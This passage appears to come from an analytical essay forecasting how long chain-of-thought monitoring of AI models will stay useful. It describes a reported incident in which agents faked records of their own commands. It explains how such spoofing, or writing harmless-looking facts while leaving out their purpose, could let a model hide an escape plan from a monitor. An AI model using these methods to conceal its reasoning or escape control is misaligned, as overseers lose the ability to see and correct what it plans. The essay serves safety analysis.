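The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 led some researchers to lower their estimates of how much planning a model would have to do silently, without writing it in its chain of thought, to escape. The agents involved faked records of their own commands, a trick called tool-call spoofing. A model that silently worked out how to do this could use the faked records to hide its later thinking, so it would not need to plan the whole escape silently. Others reply that the incident provides little evidence about evading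 monitors, because OpenAI wasn't monitoring those agents.

A model can also use its chain of thought without revealing what it plans to do. It might write down a server's address and the time of the next backup, which both look harmless, and leave out only its purpose. A monitor could then miss a plan much longer than the no-CoT horizon.

### What slow growth in depth implies

Figures from Redwood Research suggest a much later date, because opaque serial depth has grown slowly in open models. If the current maximum of about 17,000 doubled every five years, ordinary models would need nine doublings, or about 45 years, to reach the 8.6 million of the earlier example, a model that takes a thousand latent steps. A developer that adopted latent reasoning could reach that depth with its next model.

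But silent reasoning can improve without much extra depth. In experiments with open-weight models, Ward's team found that models with 30% more layers had twice the no-CoT horizon, though the comparison had several confounders and the team isn't very confident in the number. If depth alone had produced the yearly doubling, models would have needed 30% more layers every year. Open models have added layers much more slowly than that, so most of the improvement probably came from other changes, such as better pretraining. Keeping today's architectures might therefore keep chains of thought useful to a monitor for only a few years, even though it would postpone long latent reasoning for decades.

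The same number shows why looping worries people. Loops probably help much less than new layers do, but if they helped as much, doubling the depth by looping would multiply the horizon by about six, which is more than two and a half years of growth at the ordinary trend.

People who expect an early loss therefore tend to assume that Astra's jump was real and will continue, and that short plans are enough to do harm. Those who expect a later loss think Astra's result is inflated or specific to mathematics, and that serious misbehaviour needs hours of planning. For full latent reasoning, the date depends on whether a company finds a version that clearly beats text and decides to use it, which can't be predicted from a trend line.
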